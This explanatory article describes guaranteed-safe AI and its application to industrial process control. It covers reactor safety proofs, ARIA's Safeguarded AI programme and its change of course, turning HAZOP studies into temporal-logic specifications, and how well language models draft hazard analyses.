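# Guaranteed-safe AI in manufacturing and industrial process control

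## What is guaranteed-safe AI, and how are factories and plants controlled?

Guaranteed-safe AI is an approach to AI safety in which people deploy a system only if they have a mathematical guarantee about its behaviour. The name comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, whose seventeen authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They criticise the prevailing practice of testing a system, fixing any failures found and then releasing it. Testing can expose a failure but cannot show that none remain. They point out that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite several months of evaluation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also includes the approach, and ARIA, a UK research funder, set up a related programme called Safeguarded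 AI.

A guaranteed-safe system has three components besides the AI. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain about those effects. The safety specification states precisely which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that checks the AI against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces evidence, usually called a certificate, that other people can check. The AI can be of any kind, even a neural network that nobody can interpret, as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs meet the specification.

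Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a program's outputs relate to its inputs. For example, an engineer could prove that the program closes a valve whenever a thermometer reads above 90 °C. Proving that the tank behind the valve stays below 100 °C would require a model of how the tank heats up.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept guarantees of different strengths. The strongest is a proof that the system will meet the specification for every input. A weaker one is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, meaning that the true probability is never higher than the bound. Where neither is available, they also accept an estimate of such a bound that converges on the right value as the verifier gets more computing time. This estimate offers limited assurance, because an engineer deciding whether to switch on a controller has only the result of a finite computation, and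 convergence alone does not show how far off that result still is. On the paper's 0-to-10 scale of verifiers, plain convergence is level 6 and strong guarantees start at level 8. From level 8 up, the user at least knows how much of the range of possible situations remains unchecked.

The definition also sets a condition on the world model, which is probably the hardest part to meet. The model must cover every future effect of the AI and its environment that bears on the specification. Where feasible, it should over-approximate those effects, which means allowing more behaviour than the real world will ever show. For example, if a site's cooling water arrives at between 8 and 19 °C, a cautious model might let the temperature jump to any value between 5 and 25 °C at any instant. A proof that holds for every temperature history the model allows also holds for the real one. The drawback is lost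 production, because if the ranges are too wide, no controller can be proved to meet the specification, or only one that hardly ever opens the feed.

### Three kinds of production, and one reactor

The paper's eight worked examples range from translating computer code to stabilising the climate, and none involves a factory. But engineers already do some of the work that factories would need. Dalrymple and colleagues note that writing safety specifications is routine in automated controller design. Process engineers have also long built mathematical models of their equipment.

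The form of such a model depends on the kind of production. *Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 Manufacturing Profile* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes three kinds. Discrete manufacturing carries out a series of operations on separate items, as in the assembly of mechanical parts. Batch processing takes a quantity of material through distinct steps, with a definite start and end, as in beverage making. Continuous processing runs without a break, as in an oil refinery. Some sites use more than one of these.

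What a safety guarantee has to prove depends on the kind of production. In a continuous plant, the aim is to hold conditions near a steady operating point, where a linear approximation of the equations is often adequate, according to Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*. A batch process starts from much the same conditions each time, passes through a wide range of states without settling, and stops after a finite time. The linear approximation is therefore often inadequate, and a guarantee has to cover the whole trajectory. On an assembly line, the dangerous mistakes tend to involve order and position, such as a press closing while a robot arm is still inside it, and models with discrete states suit these better than equations for heat do.

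A small chemical reactor shows most of the difficulties of process control. Suppose a reaction in a stirred tank releases heat. One valve feeds in the reactant, and coolant running through a jacket around the tank carries the heat away. The reaction speeds up as the tank gets hotter, and a faster reaction releases more heat. The temperature holds as long as the jacket removes heat as fast as the reaction releases it. Past some point it can't, and the heating accelerates by itself, which chemical engineers call thermal runaway. Closing the feed valve keeps fresh reactant out, but the reactant already in the tank can keep reacting. The process is continuous if the tank has a steady outflow, and fed-batch if the operators feed the tank gradually and empty it only at the end.

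### The layers of control

Control of the tank starts with a loop, in which a sensor measures the temperature and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and calculates a command, which an actuator (here the feed valve) carries out. Cycle times for such loops range from milliseconds to minutes, according to NIST's 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*. Operational technology means computers that monitor or move physical equipment.

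The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs a program and sets actuators. Much of the program is logic, timing and counting, such as keeping the feed shut until the stirrer is running. For quantities that need constant adjustment, the standard rule is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which bases each correction on the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. On a car assembly line, PLCs may be the main controllers, with little human involvement. A refinery or large chemical works usually has a distributed control system, in which a supervisory computer sends set points to many local controllers, including PLCs, and collects their data. Dividing the work this way limits the damage from a single fault.

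A simple PID loop follows one measurement and doesn't account for limits elsewhere in the plant. Model predictive control (MPC), one layer up, uses a model of the plant to plan a sequence of moves over a future horizon, within limits on temperatures, flows and other variables. It applies the first move, takes new measurements and plans again. In chemical plants, this cycle typically runs at the slower end of the range that NIST gives. An MPC on the tank could cut the feed before the temperature starts to rise, because the model predicts the rise.

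The set points for MPC come from economic decisions. In the scheme that Himmel and colleagues describe, a layer called real-time optimisation picks the most profitable steady operating point at current prices, every few hours or days. Scheduling determines what to make, on which equipment and when, over days or weeks. *Hierarchical planning-scheduling-control* (2023) gives an example of a producer with three sites. At one site, the schedule has to fit batches of one intermediate and four products onto two machines at seven points in time, and each batch is then a separate control problem. *The Control and Optimization Hierarchy*, a section of the textbook *Process Control*, puts corporate planning at the top, with decisions made weekly, monthly or quarterly.

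*Supervisory control*, a set of lecture slides by the process-control researcher Sigurd Skogestad, describes real-time optimisation as rare in industry. MPC is well established in refining and petrochemicals, but it is much less common overall than people expected when it took off around 1990, and manual control is still common. So in many plants the layer above the PID loops is a human operator. A world model for such a plant has to cover what the operator might do, and nobody has an accurate model of how a tired operator behaves. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for every one of them. This is sound, but it can be very conservative if the set includes opening the feed at the wrong moment.

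Machine learning could be used at any layer, and Himmel and colleagues distinguish two ways of using it. A learned model can replace the plant equations, or supply terms that the physics leaves out, while a conventional controller still chooses the control actions. Alternatively, the learned function can be the controller, such as a neural network that imitates an MPC too slow for the available hardware, or one that supplies set points in place of real-time optimisation. The difference matters greatly for a guarantee, because the verifier checks a learned controller but relies on a learned plant model if that model serves as the world model. An error in the plant model can then make the proof worthless without anyone noticing.

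Official guidance mostly covers more modest uses. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which lists established and potential uses of AI at each level of a plant. Some PLCs run small pre-trained models for tasks such as spotting anomalies. In supervisory systems, models look for early signs of equipment trouble, and at site level they predict maintenance needs and make recommendations to operators. Large language models belong mainly in the business networks above these levels. CISA and its partners say they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The agencies also advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, but they acknowledge that when AI does influence control directly, problems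 can escalate before operators notice. The chance that a human check may come too late is a fair reason to want a proof of safety beforehand.

Many hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. It is often independent of the ordinary control layer, called the basic process control system, so that a failure in that layer does not disable the protection.

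### What a guarantee for the reactor would consist of

For the stirred tank, the world model is a heat balance. The change in temperature depends on the heat that the reaction releases, minus the heat that the jacket and any flow through the tank carry off. The model includes a range for each quantity that the engineers don't know exactly, such as the coolant temperature. The safety specification is a temperature that the tank must never exceed. The certificate is a proof that the controller's valve movements keep the tank within that limit, from every permitted starting state and for every value in the ranges. A temperature limit is a number, so it is easier to specify than most of what AI safety researchers would like to specify. For example, a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs a definition of harm, and people disagree about the edge cases.

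A guarantee is relative to its world model and its specification. The proof is about the heat balance, so it applies to the real tank only as far as the heat balance describes that tank. If deposits in the jacket reduce the cooling to below the range in the model, the reaction can still run away, even though the proof remains mathematically valid. The specification can also be incomplete. If it limits only the temperature, and the reaction also gives off gas, the controller can meet the specification while the pressure rises until the vessel bursts.

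People who certify older kinds of critical system worry more about these gaps than about the proof. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) list eight steps in engineering a system such as an autopilot and find only three of them in guaranteed-safe AI: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements and verifying the system. The missing steps include hazard analysis, which identifies circumstances that could lead to harm, and requirements validation, which checks that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. They write that no accident in modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, and that all the failures trace back to requirements validation. Their example is the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, whose engineers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor. However, people wrote that software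 and could read it. Bloomfield and Rushby expect machine-learned systems to be difficult to verify, so a reactor with a learned controller would have problems with both verification and requirements validation.

In response to doubts about world models, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that the guarantee can account for uncertainty about the model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If engineers have proved a controller safe relative to the model for n steps, their confidence that it is safe in reality should be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a controller that acts once a second, an ε of one in a million gives a lower bound of about 92% over a day and practically zero over a year. The proof then no longer supports any claim about the year,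 though a runaway reaction in the tank may still be unlikely, since a model can be wrong in harmless ways. To reach 99% for a year, ε would have to be about three in ten billion, which is equivalent to the model's heat balance being wrong roughly once a century.

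## Why was industrial control proposed as an early target, and what became of the proposal?

ARIA's £59m Safeguarded AI programme set out to build what *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes. David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, was the programme's first director. Under the original plan, mathematicians and software engineers would make tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. A machine-learning team would train AI systems to use the tools, and applications teams would then try the result on real problems.

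*Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's August 2024 call for proposals, lists twenty candidate application domains, two of which directly concern production. One is "industrial (e.g. chemical) process operations". The other is the monitoring and tuning of bioreactors, the vessels in which living cells make vaccines and drugs. Industrial control was probably not the favourite, since power grids, transport and telecommunications head the list with several sub-topics each, while chemical processing gets a single line near the end.

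ARIA wanted the applications to disprove the view that guaranteed-safe AI has no economic value beyond that of ordinary AI. By 2028 it hoped to have an operator using such a system in daily work, in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. This aim also explains why ARIA chose physical systems over verified software, even though it considered software highly suitable. AI researchers already believed that software verification was possible and valuable, so another success there would change few minds.

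### How well production fits ARIA's criteria

The call gives seven criteria for an early demonstration:

- **Scalable problems:** teams can pose the same problem in versions that run from simple to complex.
- **Known science:** the difficulty comes from the number of moving parts or the computing time, and not from unsolved science or from quantities that are hard to measure.
- **Predictability:** small differences in the starting state do not swamp the prediction.
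- **Need for trust:** unreliability is what currently keeps automation and AI out.
- **Bias:** the data and language models are free of systemic bias, or the team has a plan for dealing with it.
- **Large value:** successful deployment would be worth billions of pounds in total.
- **Existing baseline:** people already have some way of doing the job, with which they can compare a new system.

Continuous chemical processing fits most of these well. A team could start with one stirred tank, add a distillation column and work up to a whole site. The heat and mass balances are well established, and temperatures, pressures and flows are easy to measure, although measuring the mixture's composition may require a laboratory sample. The plant is predictable near a steady operating point but much less so at the edge of thermal runaway, where a degree or two in the coolant can determine whether the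 heating stops. A good specification keeps the tank well away from that edge, but someone still has to work out where it is. Systemic bias is a minor worry here, but plant records have a related fault. They come almost entirely from normal operation, so they contain little about the states that matter most for safety.

The commercial case is weaker. PID loops and MPC provide an excellent baseline, so a refinery that already runs MPC has less to gain, and ARIA doesn't estimate the improvement over MPC. The need for trust also explains only part of the limited adoption. CISA and its partners advise limiting active control by AI, which is a barrier of the kind ARIA had in mind. But real-time optimisation, which doesn't need AI, is rare in industry too, according to Skogestad's slides. Something else must be holding it back, possibly the cost of building and maintaining plant models. A safety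 guarantee would add to that cost, because it needs a model whose errors have known limits.

Scientifically, bioreactors are the least suitable target. *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, which the start-up HASH wrote as part of ARIA's programme, describes making biological drugs as far more sensitive to process conditions than making chemically synthesised ones, with variable yields and less predictable cycle times. Experiments to improve a model are slow and expensive because each one takes a whole production run, and operators often learn the most important quantities only from occasional samples. Scaling up is also difficult because a large vessel mixes and sheds heat differently from a small one. When a drug moves from the laboratory to the factory, engineers adjust the recipe step by step and rely heavily on experienced operators. The baseline is therefore a recipe plus the operators'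 knowledge, and it is hard to compare anything with that knowledge.

The need for trust, on the other hand, is probably greatest for bioreactors. Buckley and O'Connell (2026), in *Is Your AI Model Trustworthy And Credible In GMP Processes?*, note that drug makers working under good manufacturing practice (GMP) have to validate every component. HASH adds that a manufacturer can lose a batch to a minor deviation. The value could be large too. HASH cites an estimate that "golden batch" methods, which steer production towards the conditions of the best past batches, raise yields by 10% and cut rejected batches by 30%. The estimate covers such methods in general, and HASH has a commercial interest in the field, so these figures are weak evidence of what a proof would be worth.

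Discrete assembly is missing from ARIA's list, although robots working among people have their own entry. The mechanics are well understood, positions are easy to measure, and errors seldom build up because each item starts the cycle afresh. A team can begin with one station and add more, but the combined states multiply, so ten stations with four states each have about a million. Many lines also have little need for AI that must be trusted, because they repeat a fixed sequence that hand-written PLC code already runs. Proving that a press can't close on a robot arm mostly means proving something about that code, using a simple model of the two machines. This is close to software verification, which ARIA had left out. AI is more useful where a robot must decide something new, such as how to grasp a part that arrives at an odd angle, but friction and contact make the physics of such tasks harder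 to model.

### The industrial pilots

ARIA set aside £5.4m for a first phase with about ten teams, and a little over £8m for a second phase with two to four. First-phase teams had 12 to 15 months to study customers' needs, find data or simulators, draft models and specifications by hand, and plan a route to deployment. ARIA did not expect them to produce working controllers in that phase. The second phase was to yield a proof of concept and then a product. Nine teams won first-phase funding, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Oxford's two projects dealt with business processes and with coordinating electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid.

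The University of Birmingham and the drug company AstraZeneca have a project on biopharmaceutical manufacturing. It runs from 27 January 2025 to 30 November 2027, according to the university's official project record, *Safeguarded AI TA3*. That end date is unexplained, because ARIA had planned to fund the first phase only until March 2026. The project may have received one of the extensions ARIA later considered for a few teams that had made exceptional progress, but nothing in the record confirms this. A funding aggregator also lists a project called SHIELD at the Manufacturing Technology Centre, a British research organisation, though the listing is weak evidence of what the project involves. As of December 2026, neither project appears to have made any results public.

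HASH's pilot, on pharmaceutical supply chains, is better documented. HASH interviewed more than 80 professionals at over 40 companies. One use it proposes is inside the factory, where an AI system would recommend mixing times, temperatures and other settings for a drug's first full-scale batches. A safety layer would reject any recommendation that breaks the limits on temperature, heating rate, pressure or stirring speed, either directly or in simulation.

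This safety layer doesn't guarantee safety. HASH describes Safeguarded AI in general as producing a certificate that a machine can check, but rejecting settings after a simulation doesn't produce one. Simulation, like testing, covers only the conditions that someone has tried. Even if every setting in a recipe is within its limit, the stirred tank could still overheat at a coolant temperature that nobody had simulated.

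HASH then gave priority to pilots in supply chain management, where the decision logic is clearer and the work depends less on hardware. Data from manufacturing equipment may be available only on the machine itself, some uses would need new sensors, and much of process control depends on judgement that nobody has written down. Each of these practical obstacles makes a world model harder to build. Many interviewees also wanted people to approve the AI's decisions before they took effect, so even a proven controller might at first have only recommended actions.

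### The change of course

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and redirected its £18m, which it had planned to give to a single non-profit, to the tools. It had already offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they wrote full proposals. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple attributed the decision to rapid progress in general-purpose AI models. He expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help, and he thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen none of the applicants.

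ARIA then dropped the second phase of "cyber-physical" applications, in which software acts on physical processes, but allowed the first-phase projects to run to their planned end. On its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA explains that it had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of supplying powerful AI, in which a customer would get a system with a guarantee for one job instead of open-ended access to a chatbot. The plan assumed that companies might hold back models that could do serious harm as well as good, and ARIA decided that events had proved this assumption wrong.

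Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives a related reason in the revised programme thesis of May 2026. The original thesis sought a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's actions against a world model and a specification. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on this has become less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient (*Safeguarded AI*, 2026).

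Cybersecurity follows from that aim. ARIA argued in its cybersecurity call that AI is making it much easier to find and exploit flaws in software, and an attacker needs only one way in. ARIA is now spending £22m on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove software and hardware secure. The two phases of the earlier applications plan would have cost about £14m in total. In November 2026 the only open call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page was for more cybersecurity work. Verified software, which ARIA had passed over in 2024 because people already believed in it, had thus become the programme's main application.

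Dalrymple's leading idea in November 2025 was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems, where connections that once ran over dedicated wires now use the internet. A chemical plant could use one too. But a firewall protects only against outsiders, so it wouldn't stop the plant's own controller from opening the feed valve too far and overheating the tank.

ARIA's stated reasons did not include the difficulty of industrial control. ARIA cancelled the second phase while first-phase projects were still running, so it can't have been reacting to their final results. A team might have put a controller on a real process in the second phase. The decision reflects ARIA's priorities, but it is poor evidence about whether a reactor can have a useful guarantee. Progress in general-purpose AI, the main reason for the first cancellation, arguably makes such a guarantee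 more feasible, because AI that can write formal models and proofs would make both easier to produce. Engineers would still need to find out the physical state of the plant, such as how much deposit has built up in a cooling jacket.

One of the reasons concerns feasibility. Dalrymple said that feedback comes much faster in information technology than elsewhere. ARIA's security teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build, so they find out quickly if a component is weak. Demonstrations in industrial control are slow, whatever the state of the mathematics. A new reactor controller would need a hazard review and the site's permission before it could run, and even a year without an accident would prove little because such accidents are rare.

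Ammann still lists industrial process control as a possible application, along with bioreactor monitoring and tuning, and expects the programme to move towards physical systems as its tools mature. Some of these systems would pair a main controller with a monitor and a backup. The target value is now hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Ammann leaves open whether ARIA will hold another applications call in 2027. The programme is due to end that December, so an industrial team would have less than a year to do work that the original plan scheduled over about three years.

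## How does a hazard study become a formal safety specification?

Before a team can prove anything about a controller, it has to write down what the plant must never do. In the process industries, this usually starts with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the consultancy Primatech describes as the most widely used way of analysing process hazards. A team goes through the plant's drawings and fills in a worksheet in ordinary language. A verifier can't use the worksheet directly, and translating it into a formula tends to lose some of the team's meaning.

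The team divides the plant into nodes, such as a vessel or a stretch of pipe, and states the design intent of each, for example 40 litres of coolant a minute through the reactor's jacket. It then applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure. "No" applied to "flow" gives the deviation "no flow". For each deviation, it looks for causes, works out the consequences and lists the existing safeguards. If the safeguards look too weak, the team records an action for someone to follow up.

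A hazard study is slow work. Pasman and Rogers note in *HAZOP* that brainstorming is so tiring that the usual advice is to limit sessions to half a day. Plants also tend to repeat the study about every five years because equipment and operations change.

For the stirred tank, one row of the worksheet might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | Coolant line to the reactor jacket |
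| Guide word and deviation | No: no coolant flow |
| Causes | Coolant pump stops, or coolant valve sticks shut |
| Consequence | Temperature rises, reaction speeds up, pressure bursts the vessel |
| Safeguards | High-temperature alarm, automatic feed shut-off, relief valve |

### From a row to a formula

Engineers then collect the automatic safeguards in a cause-and-effect matrix. Each row is a cause, each column is an effect, and a mark in a cell means that the cause should trigger the effect. In the reactor's matrix, the rows "temperature above trip value" and "no coolant flow" would both have a mark under "close feed valve".

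*Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego et al., 2025) treats such a matrix as a set of Boolean formulas, which combine true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not". An effect is triggered when all the causes that share any one label are true. With two different labels, the reactor's entry means that the feed must close if the temperature is above the trip value or the coolant has stopped. IEC 61511, the safety standard for instrumented protection in the process industry, recommends these matrices, along with state machines and logic diagrams.

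A matrix works best for logic without memory. It doesn't show how quickly the valve must close, or whether the valve may open again a moment later. Temporal logic can express both. Suppose that T is the temperature reading in °C, that the trip value is 145 °C and that the valve has ten seconds to close:

G ( T > 145 → F[0,10] closed )

G means "at every moment", and the arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be too". F[0,10] means "at some moment within the next ten seconds". Without the time limit, F would mean only "eventually", and a valve that closed days later would still satisfy the specification.

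The formula still falls short of what the HAZOP team had in mind. A valve that closed for an instant and reopened would satisfy it, as long as it did the same every ten seconds while the tank stayed hot. A stricter version is:

G ( T > 145 → F[0,10] ( closed W reset ) )

W stands for "weak until", which means the valve has to stay closed until someone resets the trip, or forever if nobody does. An engineer would also have to decide whether "closed" refers to the controller's command or the valve's actual position, since a stuck valve can receive the command and stay open.

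### Where the trip value comes from

The 145 °C comes from a calculation about the tank. A plant has several limits for each important quantity, one inside another. For the reactor they might be:

| Limit | Temperature | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Normal range | 118–122 °C | The ordinary control layer keeps the tank here |
| Alarm | 130 °C | An operator should step in |
| Trip | 145 °C | The safety instrumented system closes the feed |
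| Safe operating limit | 150 °C | Above this, nobody knows that the tank is safe |
| Design limit | 180 °C | The manufacturer rated the vessel up to this temperature |

The gaps between the limits give people and equipment time to act. Process safety time is the time from a failure to the hazardous event if nothing intervenes. Suppose the coolant stops while the tank is at 120 °C, and the tank can heat by at most 2 °C a minute while it is below the safe operating limit. The tank then takes at least 15 minutes to reach 150 °C, and the alarm comes at least 7.5 minutes before the trip.

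Engineers set the trip by working backwards from the safe operating limit. Suppose the temperature can keep rising for up to 90 seconds after the reading passes the trip value. In that time the tank can heat up by 2 × 1.5 = 3 °C. The sensor may also read up to 2 °C too low. The trip value can therefore be at most 150 − 3 − 2 = 145 °C.

This calculation is a small safety proof. When the reading reaches 145 °C, the real temperature is at most 147 °C. It can rise by at most another 3 °C, so it never exceeds 150 °C. The heating rate, sensor error and response time used in the proof come from the world model.

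The controller and the valve account for only ten of the 90 seconds. During the other 80, the reactant already in the tank keeps reacting. If a lot of unreacted feed has built up, the temperature may keep rising for much longer than 80 seconds, even though the valve closed on time and the controller satisfied its formula.

The calculation has to use the fastest heating rate possible at any temperature up to the limit. The present rate can be far too low, since reaction rates roughly double with every 10 °C rise. If the tank heats at 2 °C a minute without coolant at 150 °C, it heats at only 0.25 °C a minute at 120 °C. An engineer who used the lower figure would allow for a rise of less than half a degree during the response and set the trip at about 147.6 °C. With the sensor reading 2 °C low, the tank would already be at 149.6 °C when the trip acted, and it would pass the limit about 11 seconds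 later.

An operator could easily be misled in the same way, because the temperature seems to drift slowly for most of the 50 minutes. At these rates, the tank takes about 29 minutes to warm from 120 to 130 °C but only about 7 minutes from 140 to 150 °C.

### What the formula leaves out

Some worksheet entries are too vague to formalise. "Less coolant flow" could mean 90% of normal flow or 20%, and the tank may be safe at one but not the other. "Operator to monitor temperature" has no threshold or deadline. Someone has to supply the numbers later, perhaps without knowing what the team meant.

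The worksheet may also omit a hazard that the team discussed. *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* (Rushton, Gowers and colleagues) surveyed ten companies and found that a small minority recorded only the items that needed action. A team at such a company would leave out the coolant row if it thought the existing feed shut-off was good enough. An engineer who built the specification from that worksheet would then miss the case that the shut-off is meant to handle.

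A HAZOP can also miss combined failures, because it generally considers one deviation at a time. Primatech lists multiple and compound deviations among the method's weaknesses. Suppose one power supply serves both the coolant pump and the temperature sensor. If it fails, the cooling stops and the sensor reading, T, may freeze at 120 °C. The tank then overheats, but the formula remains true because T never exceeds 145.

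Start-up, shutdown and maintenance need separate treatment. Guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence compares starting and stopping a continuous plant to running a batch plant with a very long cycle, which calls for a different procedure. Rushton and colleagues surveyed companies and found that they varied in how far they studied such modes separately, and judged some of their procedures deficient. Tew and Bridges (2017) write in *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* that most analyses address less than 10% of the hazards of start-up, shutdown and online maintenance. They work for a consultancy that carries out such analyses, so they may overstate the problem, but their claim is broadly consistent with the survey. A single extra condition in a formula can create the same gap. If engineers make the trip apply only when "mode = running", the formula places no requirement on the controller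 during start-up.

Hazards that nobody has thought of are the hardest to formalise. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a reactor explosion in 2014 at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, during a restart after maintenance. The operators were warming the reactor with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. The two reacted and produced gas, and the liquid in a separation vessel rose above its maximum level. A protection system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices.

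The protection system worked as its designers intended. An engineer could have written its requirement as "whenever the liquid level is too high, the gas outlet is closed" and correctly proved that the system met it, but the reactor would still have exploded. The operators also had no display of how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the start-up was going too slowly and added heat.

### How complete are hazard studies?

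A HAZOP team has to consider every guide word for every node. Rushton and colleagues say that the resulting list of deviations can be close to complete, but that the team may still fail to recognise a cause or a consequence. Suokas's 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, compared parallel analyses of the same object and attributed many omissions to the search procedure, which works more like a heuristic than an algorithm. Because the specification comes from this search, it is not guaranteed to include every hazard, even though a verifier can check every case it covers.

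Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, tried to measure how much hazard studies miss. They collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a database, and judged which contributing factors an analyst would have identified beforehand. Across HAZOP and three other methods, they judged that 55% of the factors would have been identified. The figure was 66% for physical factors, 49% for human factors, and 33% for management and information factors. Maintenance errors, design errors and misreadings of the state of the process were especially hard to identify.

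These figures are old and don't isolate HAZOP. They also depend on the researchers' judgement of what a study would have found, and it is hard to judge that fairly once the accident is known. But they are among the few attempts to compare hazard analysis with real events, and even the best figure leaves out a third of the physical factors. HAZOP studies also vary in completeness. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) compared 16 Indonesian worksheets with the plants' drawings and found that the share of safeguards listed varied significantly with the facilitator's experience.

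Accident records also suggest that specifications deserve more attention than they get. *Out of control* (2003), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, includes the regulator's analysis of 34 incidents involving control systems. Inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of them, against 15% for design and implementation, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004). The analysis dates from 1995, and HSE did not present the incidents as a random sample. Still, proving that the program met its specification would not have corrected the inadequate specifications behind the largest group of incidents.

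### An alternative that starts from control

Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. Analysts first name the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw the control structure, which includes operators and managers as well as machines, and ask when each control action would be unsafe. Finally, they look for scenarios that could lead to those unsafe actions, such as a missing measurement or a wrong belief about the state of the plant.

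For the action "close the feed valve", analysts would ask what happens if the controller doesn't close it, closes it too late, or reopens it too soon. They would also ask whether closing it could do harm, for example when cold feed is helping to cool the tank. The answers are already close to temporal logic. The question about reopening leads to the "until reset" part of the formula, which the HAZOP row didn't contain. But STPA doesn't supply the 145 °C or the ten seconds, so engineers still need the heat balance for those numbers.

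Leveson considers a 2022 study of a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertiliser plant the best comparison of HAZOP and STPA so far. An expert HAZOP team produced 436 actions before the plant started up. None addressed the need to close a seal-gas supply valve when a downstream reactor tripped, and this omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that did not know about the fire later found the problem with less than half the people and time.

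The result is impressive, but it comes from one plant, and the main test was an incident that HAZOP was already known to have missed. It can't show how many hazards HAZOP would catch that STPA would miss. Leveson also has a stake in STPA, though she acknowledges that comparisons in the process industry are only beginning. Using both methods on a hazardous plant seems reasonable, since STPA added relatively little work to the HAZOP in this case.

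### Language models as analysts and translators

Language models can now draft a HAZOP worksheet in minutes. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) reports about 200 rows in 20 minutes. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared an expert-prepared worksheet with those of four models given the same piping and instrumentation diagram and prompt. All four models scored above 86% on F1, a measure of similarity that penalises both missing and superfluous content, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid.

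A worksheet can evidently resemble an expert's without being right. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models would probably do better. The range is also not much above that of HAZID, an expert system from around 2000. Pasman and Rogers recount that its evaluators judged roughly 10% to 30% of its scenarios correct and useful, though the two tests are too different to compare directly.

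The models in Lee and colleagues' study also relied heavily on procedural safeguards, such as instructions to operators. This is a particular drawback for formal specification, because an instruction like "check the coolant regularly" contains no property of the feed valve that a verifier could prove.

Progress is hard to measure because reference worksheets are scarce and imperfect. Liang and Sin found few industrial worksheets they could treat as correct answers, so they compared workflows with one another and asked experts for their opinions. Experts can also miss real hazards, and if a model found one of these, a similarity score against the expert worksheet would count it as an error.

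*Automated HAZOP from STID and Simulation*, from the Norwegian energy company Equinor, describes a more promising approach. The software builds a simulation of the process, makes copies with failed equipment, runs them and attaches the results to the worksheet rows. The consequences listed there are then based on physical calculations rather than plausible wording. Equinor presents the output as preparation for a human team, not as approval. The results still depend on whether the simulation models the chemistry correctly. A simulator of the Moerdijk reactor that left out the reaction between ethylbenzene and the catalyst would have shown a safe warm-up. STPA is no easier for models to do alone. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found weaknesses in the analyses by both ChatGPT and Gemini.

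Other researchers use language models for the later steps. In *Automating Cause–Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models*, Vyas, Gill and Mercangöz (2026) store a plant's equipment, faults and safety actions in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. A fixed query extracts the cause-and-effect rows, and a language model only rewrites them as explanations for operators and logical rules. In a test on a small mixing and bottling plant, the query produced 15 rows covering all eight faults in the graph. Every rule had valid syntax, and automatic checks found no conflicts.

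Restricting the model this way is sensible because it has little opportunity to invent equipment or thresholds. But the coverage is complete only for faults that people had already put in the graph. The query also starts from the safety actions and works back to the faults, so it would omit faults with no safety action, which are the ones a hazard analyst would want to see first.

Translating requirements into temporal logic is more advanced. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) presents REQ2LTL, a system in which a language model breaks a requirement into a structured intermediate form and fixed rules turn this into a formula. On a mix of academic and industrial requirements, all of its formulas had correct syntax and 88.4% were accurate. At that rate, a specification with 40 requirements would contain four or five wrong formulas that a syntax checker would not catch.

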